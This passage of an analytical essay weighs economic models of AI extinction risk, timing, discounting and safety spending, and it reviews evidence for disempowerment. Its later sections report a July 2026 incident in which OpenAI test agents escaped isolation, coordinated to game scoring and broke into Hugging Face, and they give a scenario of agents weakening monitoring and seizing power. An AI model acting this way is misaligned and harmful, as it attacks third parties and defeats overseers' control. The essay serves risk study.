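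The two factors may not be independent. MacAskill expects that a world that narrowly avoids extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or vulnerable later. Saving such a world would then add less value than the average surviving future would have.

The 10% figure needs defending, because many of the futures it covers would seem wonderful. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people with great freedom and hardly any conflict or unnecessary suffering. If value grows with the number of good lives, this could be worth a tiny fraction of a civilization spread across a galaxy. Society might also make unnoticed moral mistakes, such as filling the future with pleasure when knowledge and friendship matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors may multiply. A future that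 scores 70% on each of five factors would then reach only 17% of the best possible value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future by comparing gambles, with extinction as the bad outcome. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than 60% of the best future, then a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than having the utopia for certain. Many people will reject this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it isn't intuitively obvious, though they conclude that their view is probably right. Anyone who would refuse the gamble values the utopia at 60% or more by this definition, and for them preventing catastrophe regains much of its importance.

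Growiec and Prettner's formula implies the opposite. With risk aversion of 1.5, it puts people today at 99.5% of the maximum, so no future could be much better than the present. The results differ mainly because the formula's ceiling applies to one person's consumption, while value in the Forethought essays also depends on how many beings there are and what kinds of lives they lead. A modeller who combined the two approaches without noticing this could value the same future near the maximum under one and near zero under the other.

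MacAskill assigns roughly zero value to both extinction and permanent disempowerment. That may be reasonable when the comparison is a flourishing galaxy, but it is a poor guide to how good life would be for anyone living in those futures. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one must be barren. Today's world with all its harms removed might be worth no more than that.

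### The welfare of AI systems

A future run by AI could contain far more AI systems than people. Growiec and Prettner count only human welfare, which is the right measure if AI systems feel nothing. If some of them have welfare, leaving them out could reverse the ranking of the branches. Suppose a post-scarcity future contains 10 billion people with a welfare of 2 each and a trillion AI systems with a welfare of −0.05 each. The human total is 20 billion, but the overall total is −30 billion, which is worse than extinction.

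The correction could also raise a branch's value. If a misaligned AI replaced humanity with a civilization of AI systems that enjoyed their lives, a planner who counted their welfare would value that future above zero. *No Easy Eutopia* adds that people could err in either direction. They might own digital beings and treat them much worse than they should, or give them full voting rights and soon be outvoted by a population that grows much faster. Nobody knows whether AI systems will have welfare, so a modeller could at least calculate the totals with and without it.

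### Valuing only people now alive

The Forethought essays give great weight to beings who don't exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will soon die of something if nothing changes.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of disaster, launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching if

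(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on how much the medical breakthrough extends life. If people gained only 20 extra years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Discounting also matters a great deal. Bostrom's discount rate reflects only a preference for sooner over later, because he counts the chance of dying separately. At a rate of 3% a year, the break-even risk for the same choice is about 44% by his formulas. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the break-even risk would be 72%.

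The simplest model also values 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so he also tries a formula in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. With the curvature he takes from health economics, and no discounting, 1,400 years would be worth about 14 times as much as 40.

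The old, the sick and the poor would gain more than others from an early launch, since the old and the sick may not live to see a later one and the poor have less to lose. Bostrom argues that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore accept an earlier date. He thinks the opposing view, that a life is complete at about seventy, confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. That view would favour the young and longer delays.

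In his models that let safety improve over time, the best plan is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

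A more specific problem is that the simplest model scores a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom accepts this reading in a footnote. Few people would kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and adding up expected years can't explain why that would be wrong.

The model's largest omission is people who haven't been born. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned to include a second analysis, from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left it for future work that might never get done. Without that analysis, the only loss from extinction in the model is about 40 years of life for each person now alive.

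By this measure, a future that ends in human extinction can be better than one without superintelligence, if the extinction comes late enough. Suppose superintelligence ends ageing at once, and then everyone dies fifty years later. People alive today would live about 49 more years on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever built it.

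## Calculating whether timing changes the answer

Once the branches have probabilities and values, a modeller can calculate how much risk is worth taking. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who chooses between two worlds. In one, an AI takes over and the economy grows by 30% a year, but people may die out. In the other, people stay in control and growth continues at 1.75%. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts the takeover only within these limits:

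| Danger after the takeover | What the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction on a known date | Only if it comes at least 196 years later |
| Immediate extinction | A probability below 0.28% |
| Extinction after fifty years | A probability below 1.2% |
| A hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption | Never |

One passage of the paper misprints the second limit as 0.0028%. The four limits are nearly the same result, although they look like separate findings about different dangers.

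### One limit in four forms

At these settings, people today already have 99.5% of the maximum possible welfare, so a world without a takeover is worth 99.72% as much as the post-scarcity future. A planner would therefore choose the takeover only if the risk of extinction reduced that future's value by less than 0.28%.

Extinction T years after the takeover removes all the welfare from then on. Because yearly welfare barely changes, this is a share e^(−ρT) of the total, where ρ is the discount rate. If extinction has probability p, the planner accepts the takeover when

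p × e^(−ρT) < 0.0028

For immediate extinction, T is zero and the limit is 0.28%. For certain extinction, p is 1, and e^(−0.03 × 196) is about 0.0028, so T must be at least 196 years. For extinction after fifty years, the limit is 0.0028 × e^(0.03 × 50), or about 1.25%. Growiec and Prettner get 1.24% because they also include a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, which slightly lowers the limit for later extinction.

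"Never" fits the same rule. When the hazard is ε(log C₀ + gt), the share of value it removes is roughly the hazard in each year, discounted and added up:

ε × (10.8/0.03 + 0.3/0.03²) ≈ 693ε

This stays below 0.0028 if ε is below about 0.000004, which means a hazard of about 0.004% in the first year. The paper's numerical method couldn't resolve values that small, so its table shows "~0" and its summary gives the answer as "never". If the hazard has a ceiling, the planner accepts one of up to 0.0088% a year. A constant hazard of that size removes about 0.29% of the value, close to the 0.0028 (0.28%) limit above.

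Humanity's expected survival in these equally acceptable futures is 196 years when the date is known, about 1,100 years when the hazard rises, and about 11,000 years when the hazard stays near its ceiling. The figures differ because a 3% discount rate puts nearly all the value in the first 196 years, which are completely safe if the date is known but carry risk from the start under either hazard.

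### How the discount rate creates the difference

Delay matters to this planner almost entirely because of discounting. Growiec and Prettner repeat the calculation for other rates:

| Discount rate | Immediate extinction | Extinction after fifty years | Certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.080% | 0.085% | After 3,567 years |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.35% | After 613 years |
| 3% | 0.28% | 1.24% | After 196 years |
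| 5% | 0.28% | 3.3% | After 118 years |

Timing can change the planner's decision only if the risk lies between the limits in the second and third columns. A planner who discounts at 3% and expects a 1% chance of extinction should refuse the takeover if the danger is immediate and accept it if the danger is fifty years away. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the fifty-year delay matters only if the risk is between 0.080% and 0.085%.

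The paper also says that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. That is wrong for risk aversion of 1.5, where the highest acceptable risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. Ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the ceiling on welfare too, so the takeover only gets them there sooner, and the benefit of arriving early is limited however patient they are. Extinction forfeits an endless future, which becomes more valuable as the discount rate falls.

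Faster growth makes little difference for the same reason. Raising growth after the takeover from 10% to 40% a year increases the tolerated immediate risk only from 0.18% to 0.30%.

### When welfare has no ceiling

The simple rule fails for logarithmic utility, where risk aversion is 1. Welfare then rises by 0.3 units every year at 30% growth, without limit, so later years are much better than earlier ones. Extinction after T years removes more than the share e^(−ρT). It removes

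e^(−ρT) × [1 + gT / (log C₀ + g/ρ)]

At a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts either a 45% chance of immediate extinction or certain extinction after 42 years. At 42 years, the first factor in the formula is 0.28 and the second is 1.61, so their product is 0.45. The simple rule gives 26 years because it ignores how much richer people would become.

| Discount rate | Immediate extinction, logarithmic utility | Certain extinction, logarithmic utility |
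|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | After 267 years |
| 1% | 69% | After 85 years |
| 3% | 45% | After 42 years |
| 5% | 34% | After 30 years |

Here patience does make the planner more willing to risk immediate extinction. If humanity survives the takeover, it gets ever-growing abundance, most of it far in the future, and a patient planner gives that abundance more weight. If extinction is certain to come on a known date, nobody gets the distant abundance. A patient planner cares more about the years lost after that date, so insists on a later one.

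These effects work in opposite directions when extinction after fifty years is possible but not certain. At 3%, the planner would accept even certain extinction after fifty years. At 1%, the planner would accept a probability of up to 84%, and at 0.2%, up to 89%.

With risk aversion of 0.7 and a 3% discount rate, post-scarcity has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty. But the same planner accepts certain extinction only if at least about twenty years of explosive growth come first, and so would refuse a takeover that guaranteed nineteen years of such growth followed by extinction.

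### Changing the value of ordinary life

All these results use the implausibly high starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. The next table shows solutions to the same equations for lower starting levels, with risk aversion still at 1.5 and the discount rate at 3%.

| Consumption today, in multiples of subsistence | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Immediate extinction | Extinction after fifty years | Certain extinction |
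|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 430 | 0.28% | 1.3% | After 196 years |
| 100 | 18 | 6% | 27% | After 93 years |
| 16 | 6 | 16% | 68% | After 63 years |

The last row matches the value of life that Jones uses. Its limit for immediate extinction is more than fifty times the published one, though risk aversion, discounting and growth are unchanged. The paper's conclusion that the planner should avoid transformative AI unless it is "almost" completely safe therefore depends heavily on a starting value that is hard to defend.

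Much of the apparent effect of risk aversion has the same source. In the published results, the tolerated immediate risk falls from 45% to 0.28% to 0.0012% as risk aversion rises from 1 to 1.5 to 2. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption in every case, the tolerated risks are 59%, 16% and 8%. Raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 then lowers the tolerated risk by a factor of about seven, compared with tens of thousands in the published results.

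These limits apply to a takeover, so the right comparison is with the chance of doom given a takeover, not with p(doom). The rows that match Elon Musk's estimate and the superforecasters' have very different totals, 15% and 0.38%. But in both, a takeover carries a 10% chance of immediate extinction and a further 9% chance of delayed catastrophe. Suppose the delay is fifty years. With the value of life from the last row of the table, the expected loss is

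0.10 + 0.09 × 0.233 ≈ 12%

where 0.233 is the share of the value that lies beyond year fifty. This is below the limit of 16%, so the planner accepts the takeover. If the whole 19% fell at the moment of takeover, the planner would refuse. Timing alone decides the matter here.

At a starting consumption of 100, the limit is 6% and the planner refuses either way. At 47,000, the planner refuses even in the row that matches Yann LeCun's estimate, where each of the two failures has a 1% probability. With the published starting value, timing would rarely matter for estimates like these, because the risks are far above both limits.

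The alternative to a takeover also matters. If people could stay in control and still have 10% annual growth, the 16% limit would fall to about 5%. The planner in the Musk example would then refuse the takeover despite the delay.

### Longer lives

In Jones's simple model, a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. People rely on AI more intensively until that value rises to the ratio of AI's growth rate to its yearly extinction risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio is 10. Under logarithmic utility, people reach it only when consumption has risen 55-fold, by which time they have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they reach it when consumption has risen by only 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is less than the initial value of a year of life, so people shouldn't use the AI at all.

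His second model asks what one-time risk of immediate extinction would be worth taking:

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, with death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone with risk aversion of 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises welfare far more than infinite wealth does, because the welfare gained from wealth has an upper limit.

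Jones's table covers only immediate extinction, but his formulas also work for a later date. With risk aversion of 2, growth of 10% and no medical advances, the planner would accept about a 13% chance of extinction fifty years from now, compared with 4.9% for immediate extinction. The effective discount rate in this calculation is 2%, half of which comes from people's ordinary risk of death.

Greater patience can raise or lower the maximum risk Jones finds acceptable. For infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, he lowers the effective discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Without medical advances, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. With them, it rises from 30% to 91%, because the lower death rate brings the effective discount rate close to zero, which makes the future enormously valuable if people survive.

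Part of that last result comes from population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. He gives a simpler example to show that accepting a large risk doesn't depend on this growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%. In both examples, Jones counts added years of life as the same kind of benefit as the years that extinction would remove.

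Growiec and Prettner leave medical advances out of their main calculations. They acknowledge that AI could reduce other dangers by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, which would favour the gamble, but point out that it could also design pathogens. The limits they calculate would probably rise a great deal if a successful takeover doubled people's lifespans.

### What people would pay

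A planner who can't stop transformative AI can still pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year forever to replace a risky takeover with a safe one. They use logarithmic utility, and these results assume 30% growth.

| Danger removed | 0.2% discount rate | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | Nearly all | 92% | 27% |
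| A 10% chance of immediate extinction | Nearly all | 87.5% | 81% |
| A 10% chance of immediate extinction, then a 10% chance after fifty years | Nearly all | 94% | 85% |
| The same two dangers at 1% each | 96% | 25% | 18% |

Timing can reverse the order of the first two dangers, depending on the discount rate. At 3%, people would pay more to avoid certain extinction in a century than a 10% chance of extinction now. At 5%, they would pay only a third as much to avoid the later extinction as the immediate risk. At 3%, they would give up almost all consumption to avoid a hazard that rises with consumption, even if it starts below 1% a year.

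The prices are so high because the post-scarcity future holds so much welfare. Its discounted average of yearly welfare is log C₀ + g/ρ, or 20.8 units, so a 10% chance of losing it lowers expected welfare by 2.08 units. Under logarithmic utility, cutting consumption to an eighth of its level has the same effect, since e^(−2.08) is about 0.125. At 30% growth, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years. (The paper's printed formula mistakenly uses the total for a world without a takeover, but its table uses the correct total.)

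But those seven years would be terrible. Someone who now consumes five times what they need to survive could not live on an eighth of their current consumption. The calculation doesn't show this because it assumes that everyone has the average consumption and gives up the same share of it every year. A planner who could borrow from the richer future would take much less from people in the early years.

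Unlike the risk limits, the high prices don't depend much on the inflated value of life. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, people would still give up about 91% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But that is the most they would pay to remove the danger completely, not the amount they should spend on safety research that might fail.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) includes that possibility of failure. In its main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal amount is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

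That is a lot of money for a third of a percentage point, but American regulators value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Jones gives a rough calculation with more cautious assumptions. If spending 1% more on safety reduces the risk by only 0.01% of itself, and the risk is 1%, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should be

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

This calculation counts only people now alive. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the optimal share in the main case would rise from 15.8% to 29.5%.

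In this model, the date matters mainly because it determines how long people have to prepare. If they know the danger is five years away, the best plan is to spend 16.9% of GDP a year on prevention, compared with 10.2% if it is twenty years away. The extra years let them do more, so total spending rises from about 0.8 years of GDP to about 2, and the remaining risk falls from 0.78% to 0.62%.

Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. For example, if the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar spent would cost people more than it saved.

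Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, in response to which the United States gave up about 4% of GDP. The comparison shows that people have accepted costs of this size, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's broad conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP on AI risk, more than $310 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that spending on catastrophic AI risks was around $50 million in 2020. The optimal amount is very uncertain, but the gap is so wide that most of Jones's simulations support much higher spending.

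### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that people who discover that extinction is more likely than they thought may spend less on preventing it rather than more, because the discovery makes them less patient.

Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M the yearly chance that humanity dies out. A selfish person gives next year a weight of (1 − m)(1 − M), so both risks lower it in the same way. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts less for m, because births replace deaths. If the population is constant, the weight is 1 − M. Births can't offset extinction, so M makes everyone less patient, however much they care about their descendants.

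A known extinction date, by contrast, adds nothing to the discount rate, because humanity is certain to reach every year before it. It only removes the years after that date from the calculation.

The paradox is easiest to see when the hazard is the only reason for discounting. If the hazard is 2% a year, humanity can expect to last 50 years, and cutting the hazard to 1% adds another 50. If the hazard is 5%, humanity can expect to last only 20 years, and cutting it to 4% adds just 5. The same one-point reduction is worth a tenth as much in the more dangerous world, because something else will probably kill everyone soon anyway.

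But the result depends on what the safety measure does. A measure that halves the hazard doubles humanity's expected survival in both worlds. The paradox also disappears if the danger is a single event, such as a takeover that might kill everyone at once. Removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth ten times as much as removing a 1% chance, if the future afterwards is the same.

So the paradox applies mainly to dangers spread over time, and to projects whose benefits come late. If greater fear of extinction from other catastrophes raised the planner's discount rate from 3% to 5%, the planner would worry less about an AI that might fail in fifty years. In Growiec and Prettner's main results, the tolerated risk of extinction after fifty years would rise from 1.24% to 3.3%, while the limit for immediate extinction would hardly change.

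Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe a measure will succeed can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time, which restores their patience. This works best when the measure removes most of the danger. In the example where the hazard falls from 5% to 4%, the measure is worth little, even though everyone knows it will work, because so much danger remains. People facing several serious risks may therefore have more reason to act against all of them together than against any one alone.

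### Delay that makes AI safer

In the calculations of how much risk to accept, a later catastrophe is better only because people enjoy more years first. But people may also use the time before a takeover to make the catastrophe less likely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, stronger AI and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task.

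Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of the danger comes from each month that a powerful model is in use, and some from each advance to a stronger one. Slowing down doesn't reduce the danger from the advances, but it adds months of use and the danger that comes with them. Delay therefore increases the total danger unless people use the extra time to learn something.

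In Gan's main strategy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path later. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a one-year delay that path takes only an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, and the rest can keep going to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

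Discounting hardly matters to that choice. If a safe future is worth 100 and catastrophe is worth zero, going at full speed has an expected value of 25. Waiting a year and reducing the risk to 8% has an expected value of 0.97 × 92, or about 89, at a 3% discount rate. Someone with a discount rate of 50% would still prefer to wait.

Bostrom, who counts only people alive today, finds that discounting the future usually favours a later launch of superintelligence, because the extra centuries of life it might bring count for much less. If life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch instead. He also finds that the best delay is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate speed. It is short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

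The result in Gan likewise depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The most advanced model starts about 57 times as dangerous as the proposed limit on monthly risk allows, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. At the estimated productivity, this takes at least 17 months with every computer used for safety research. A rule that allows a delay of up to a year gives the company 30 months in total, so if research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

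## Checking the model against what is observed

One way to test these models is to ask whether events so far match what each pathway implies, and what evidence would be a reason to doubt that pathway.

| Pathway | What people should see beforehand | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt takeover by a misaligned AI | Little lasting harm, with isolated cases of AI systems acting outside their limits | More capable AIs keep to their limits even when they have a real chance to break them unnoticed |
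| Takeover followed by a delayed catastrophe | Perhaps nothing alarming before the takeover, and good years after it | AIs reliably correct their own goals when circumstances change |
| Accumulating harms | Shocks that make each other worse, and slower recoveries | Recoveries stay as fast, or get faster, as AI spreads |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI does more of the work and makes more of the decisions, while people's spending, votes and protests have less effect | AI does most of the work, and people can still redirect firms and governments |

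A calm period is weak evidence against any of these. In the earlier example of falling resilience, society had a 96% chance of avoiding collapse for the first ten years, even though the yearly hazard had grown more than tenfold. The time society took to recover from ordinary shocks would have been a better guide.

Calm is even weaker evidence about whether a delayed catastrophe will happen. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the AI in charge has a flaw that creates a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. After fifty years without extinction, they should still think there is a 47.5% chance that it has the flaw.

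A bad sign can be weak evidence too, if it would probably have appeared anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that gradual disempowerment is under way, and that workers' share of income would fall with 90% probability if it were and 60% if it weren't. Seeing the share fall should raise their estimate only to about 27%.

### Disempowerment in single conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, from January 2026, is the largest study of disempowerment in real-world AI use. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

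The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

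A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
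|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the kind in the first row. The rates also vary by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

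The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects.

The rise could still come from changes in who gives ratings and why. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are troubling and 50 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves those complaints, 5 of the remaining 75 conversations are troubling, and the rate rises from 5% to 6.7% even though the number of troubling conversations hasn't changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems with an AI. The researchers don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

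The study also covers only one company's assistant, and its classifiers make mistakes, though over 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's. Because the study treats each conversation separately, 76 severe conversations in 100,000 could involve 76 people once each or one person 76 times, which would be very different social problems.

Even a perfect version of this study would not measure humanity's influence over its future. A worker who has lost their job to AI might ask Claude about a new law, understand it correctly, decide that it is unjust, and send an honest letter of protest to a government that no longer needs its citizens' work. The letter would change nothing, but by the study's definition this person would not be disempowered at all. The same definition would count a minister who believes a chatbot's conspiracy theory as severely disempowered, even if that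 minister still ran a country.

The researchers write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, and that it is more permanent and structural because it narrows what people are able to do. Measuring gradual disempowerment would require following decisions through institutions to find out whose wishes changed the result.

Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs gave more positive ratings than average, while those who showed signs of having acted against their values gave lower ones. People may therefore be content while their beliefs are influenced in ways they would object to if they recognized it, and so not notice a loss of their own influence.

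### Workers' share of income

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, which should fall if AI replaces workers. They say the US share has stayed around 60% for over a century. The official series for American businesses is less stable. The table combines averages from S&P Global (2026) with quarterly figures from Fortune (2026) and Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

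| Period | Labour's share |
|---|---|
| 1980s average | 62.4% |
| 1990s average | 61.7% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Average since the start of 2020 | 55.5% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 54.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The last figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. It is pay and benefits in the business sector divided by the value of that sector's output, though news reports often call it a share of GDP. The *Business Sector* series on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site, shows that it fell further in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 2.9%.

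In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the share fell by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average fall of about 0.4 points a year since 2000. One year is too short to establish a trend, though several more at that rate would be hard to dismiss. The figures also change as new data arrive. Indeed Hiring Lab put the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1%, 0.4 points above the figure that Popular Information later gave.

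Most of the long decline in labour's share came before modern AI, as ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. Haver Analytics reports that the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, on a measure that gives higher figures than the official one. *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026) quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that by 2022 the US share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression.

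The recent fall has several possible causes as well. For small changes,

growth in labour's share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in prices − growth in output per hour

If hourly pay rises by 4%, prices by 3% and output per hour by 2.5%, labour's share falls by 1.5%, from 54% to about 53.2%. Inflation that outpaces wages can therefore lower the share without any new technology. S&P Global reports that prices and productivity have been growing faster than wages.

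Productivity can also rise for reasons other than AI. Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the record low mostly predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of automation, slower hiring by firms that overstaffed after the pandemic, and spending on equipment.

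Taxes can also affect labour's share. Suppose output is worth 100, of which workers receive 54, owners 38 and the government 8 in tariffs and sales taxes. If those taxes rise by 2 and push up prices by the same amount, labour's share falls from 54% to 52.9%, although workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. Haver Analytics excludes such taxes, and it concluded from data up to the first quarter of 2026 that an AI-driven decline "hasn't happened yet". It reached that conclusion before the falls in the second and third quarters.

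Even if AI clearly caused a fall in labour's share of GDP, that would not necessarily mean humans as a whole were losing power. The income workers lose goes to owners, who for now are people, so the fall would at first reflect some people gaining power over others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make.

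Consumer spending could be a useful check. It makes up around 70% of US GDP, and that share should fall if firms increasingly produce for other automated firms. Gradual disempowerment is compatible with fast GDP growth, and with a stable labour share while AI is replacing few workers. Stronger evidence against it would be an economy in which AI could do most jobs and people still had as much influence as before. But if people turned out to have lost influence by then, it might be too late to reverse the loss.

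### The July 2026 break-in

The best evidence about an abrupt failure comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and some stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat.

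The evaluation group METR investigated with help from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to message each other. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass without doing the task.

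Hugging Face experienced a sudden attack over a few days, but the attack developed more gradually inside OpenAI. The agents began using their main message board on 8 July, organized large joint projects to fool the scoring system, and attacked Hugging Face on the 11th. 80,000 Hours adds that OpenAI's agents had misused other organizations' websites in May and June, though this became public only in September. The July attack was therefore a single event, but it followed earlier developments that nobody had connected.

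It also shows how a large failure can result from many small actions. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A company that tested each agent separately could have missed this danger.

That is only part of what Kasirzadeh means by an accumulative risk. In her account, each disruption also leaves society less able to survive the next. The break-in caused no major damage. In response, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, and more than 100 companies signed a call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, though without binding commitments. Incidents like this make society more resilient if they lead to better defences, but her account will look stronger if companies lose interest after a few months and the next attack does more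 harm.

The agents broke in to get a passing score, not to take over the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still thinks similar behaviour could lead to a takeover. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes a scenario in which agents hide inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and recruit each new model to their side. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents come to control it and the development of later AIs. Governments and armies may by then depend on those systems, which would let the agents seize power by force. The seizure could be abrupt, but the point of no return might come months or years earlier.

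Cotra says that, compared with the cheating by AI models known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. This is an informed impression, but nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. One reader suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and hid information because it helped them do so. That explanation is compatible with Cotra's concern, because the usual argument that AI could take over also involves an AI that finds power useful for some other goal.

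The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at 7–13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had so many long transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They did not investigate a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI discovered the attack only after the later break-in set off an alarm on 19 July.

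Late detection matters because an abrupt takeover may follow only a few warnings. Suppose that each time AI agents seriously escape control, the escape has a 10% chance of becoming a takeover and otherwise causes limited harm.

| Share of limited escapes that people notice | Average number of warnings before a takeover | Chance of a takeover with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 10% |
| Half | 4.5 | 18% |
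| One in ten | 0.9 | 53% |

The agents behave the same way in every row. Better detection can therefore turn what would have been a surprise into the last of several incidents, but this helps only if people act on the earlier ones.

### Oversight for different pathways

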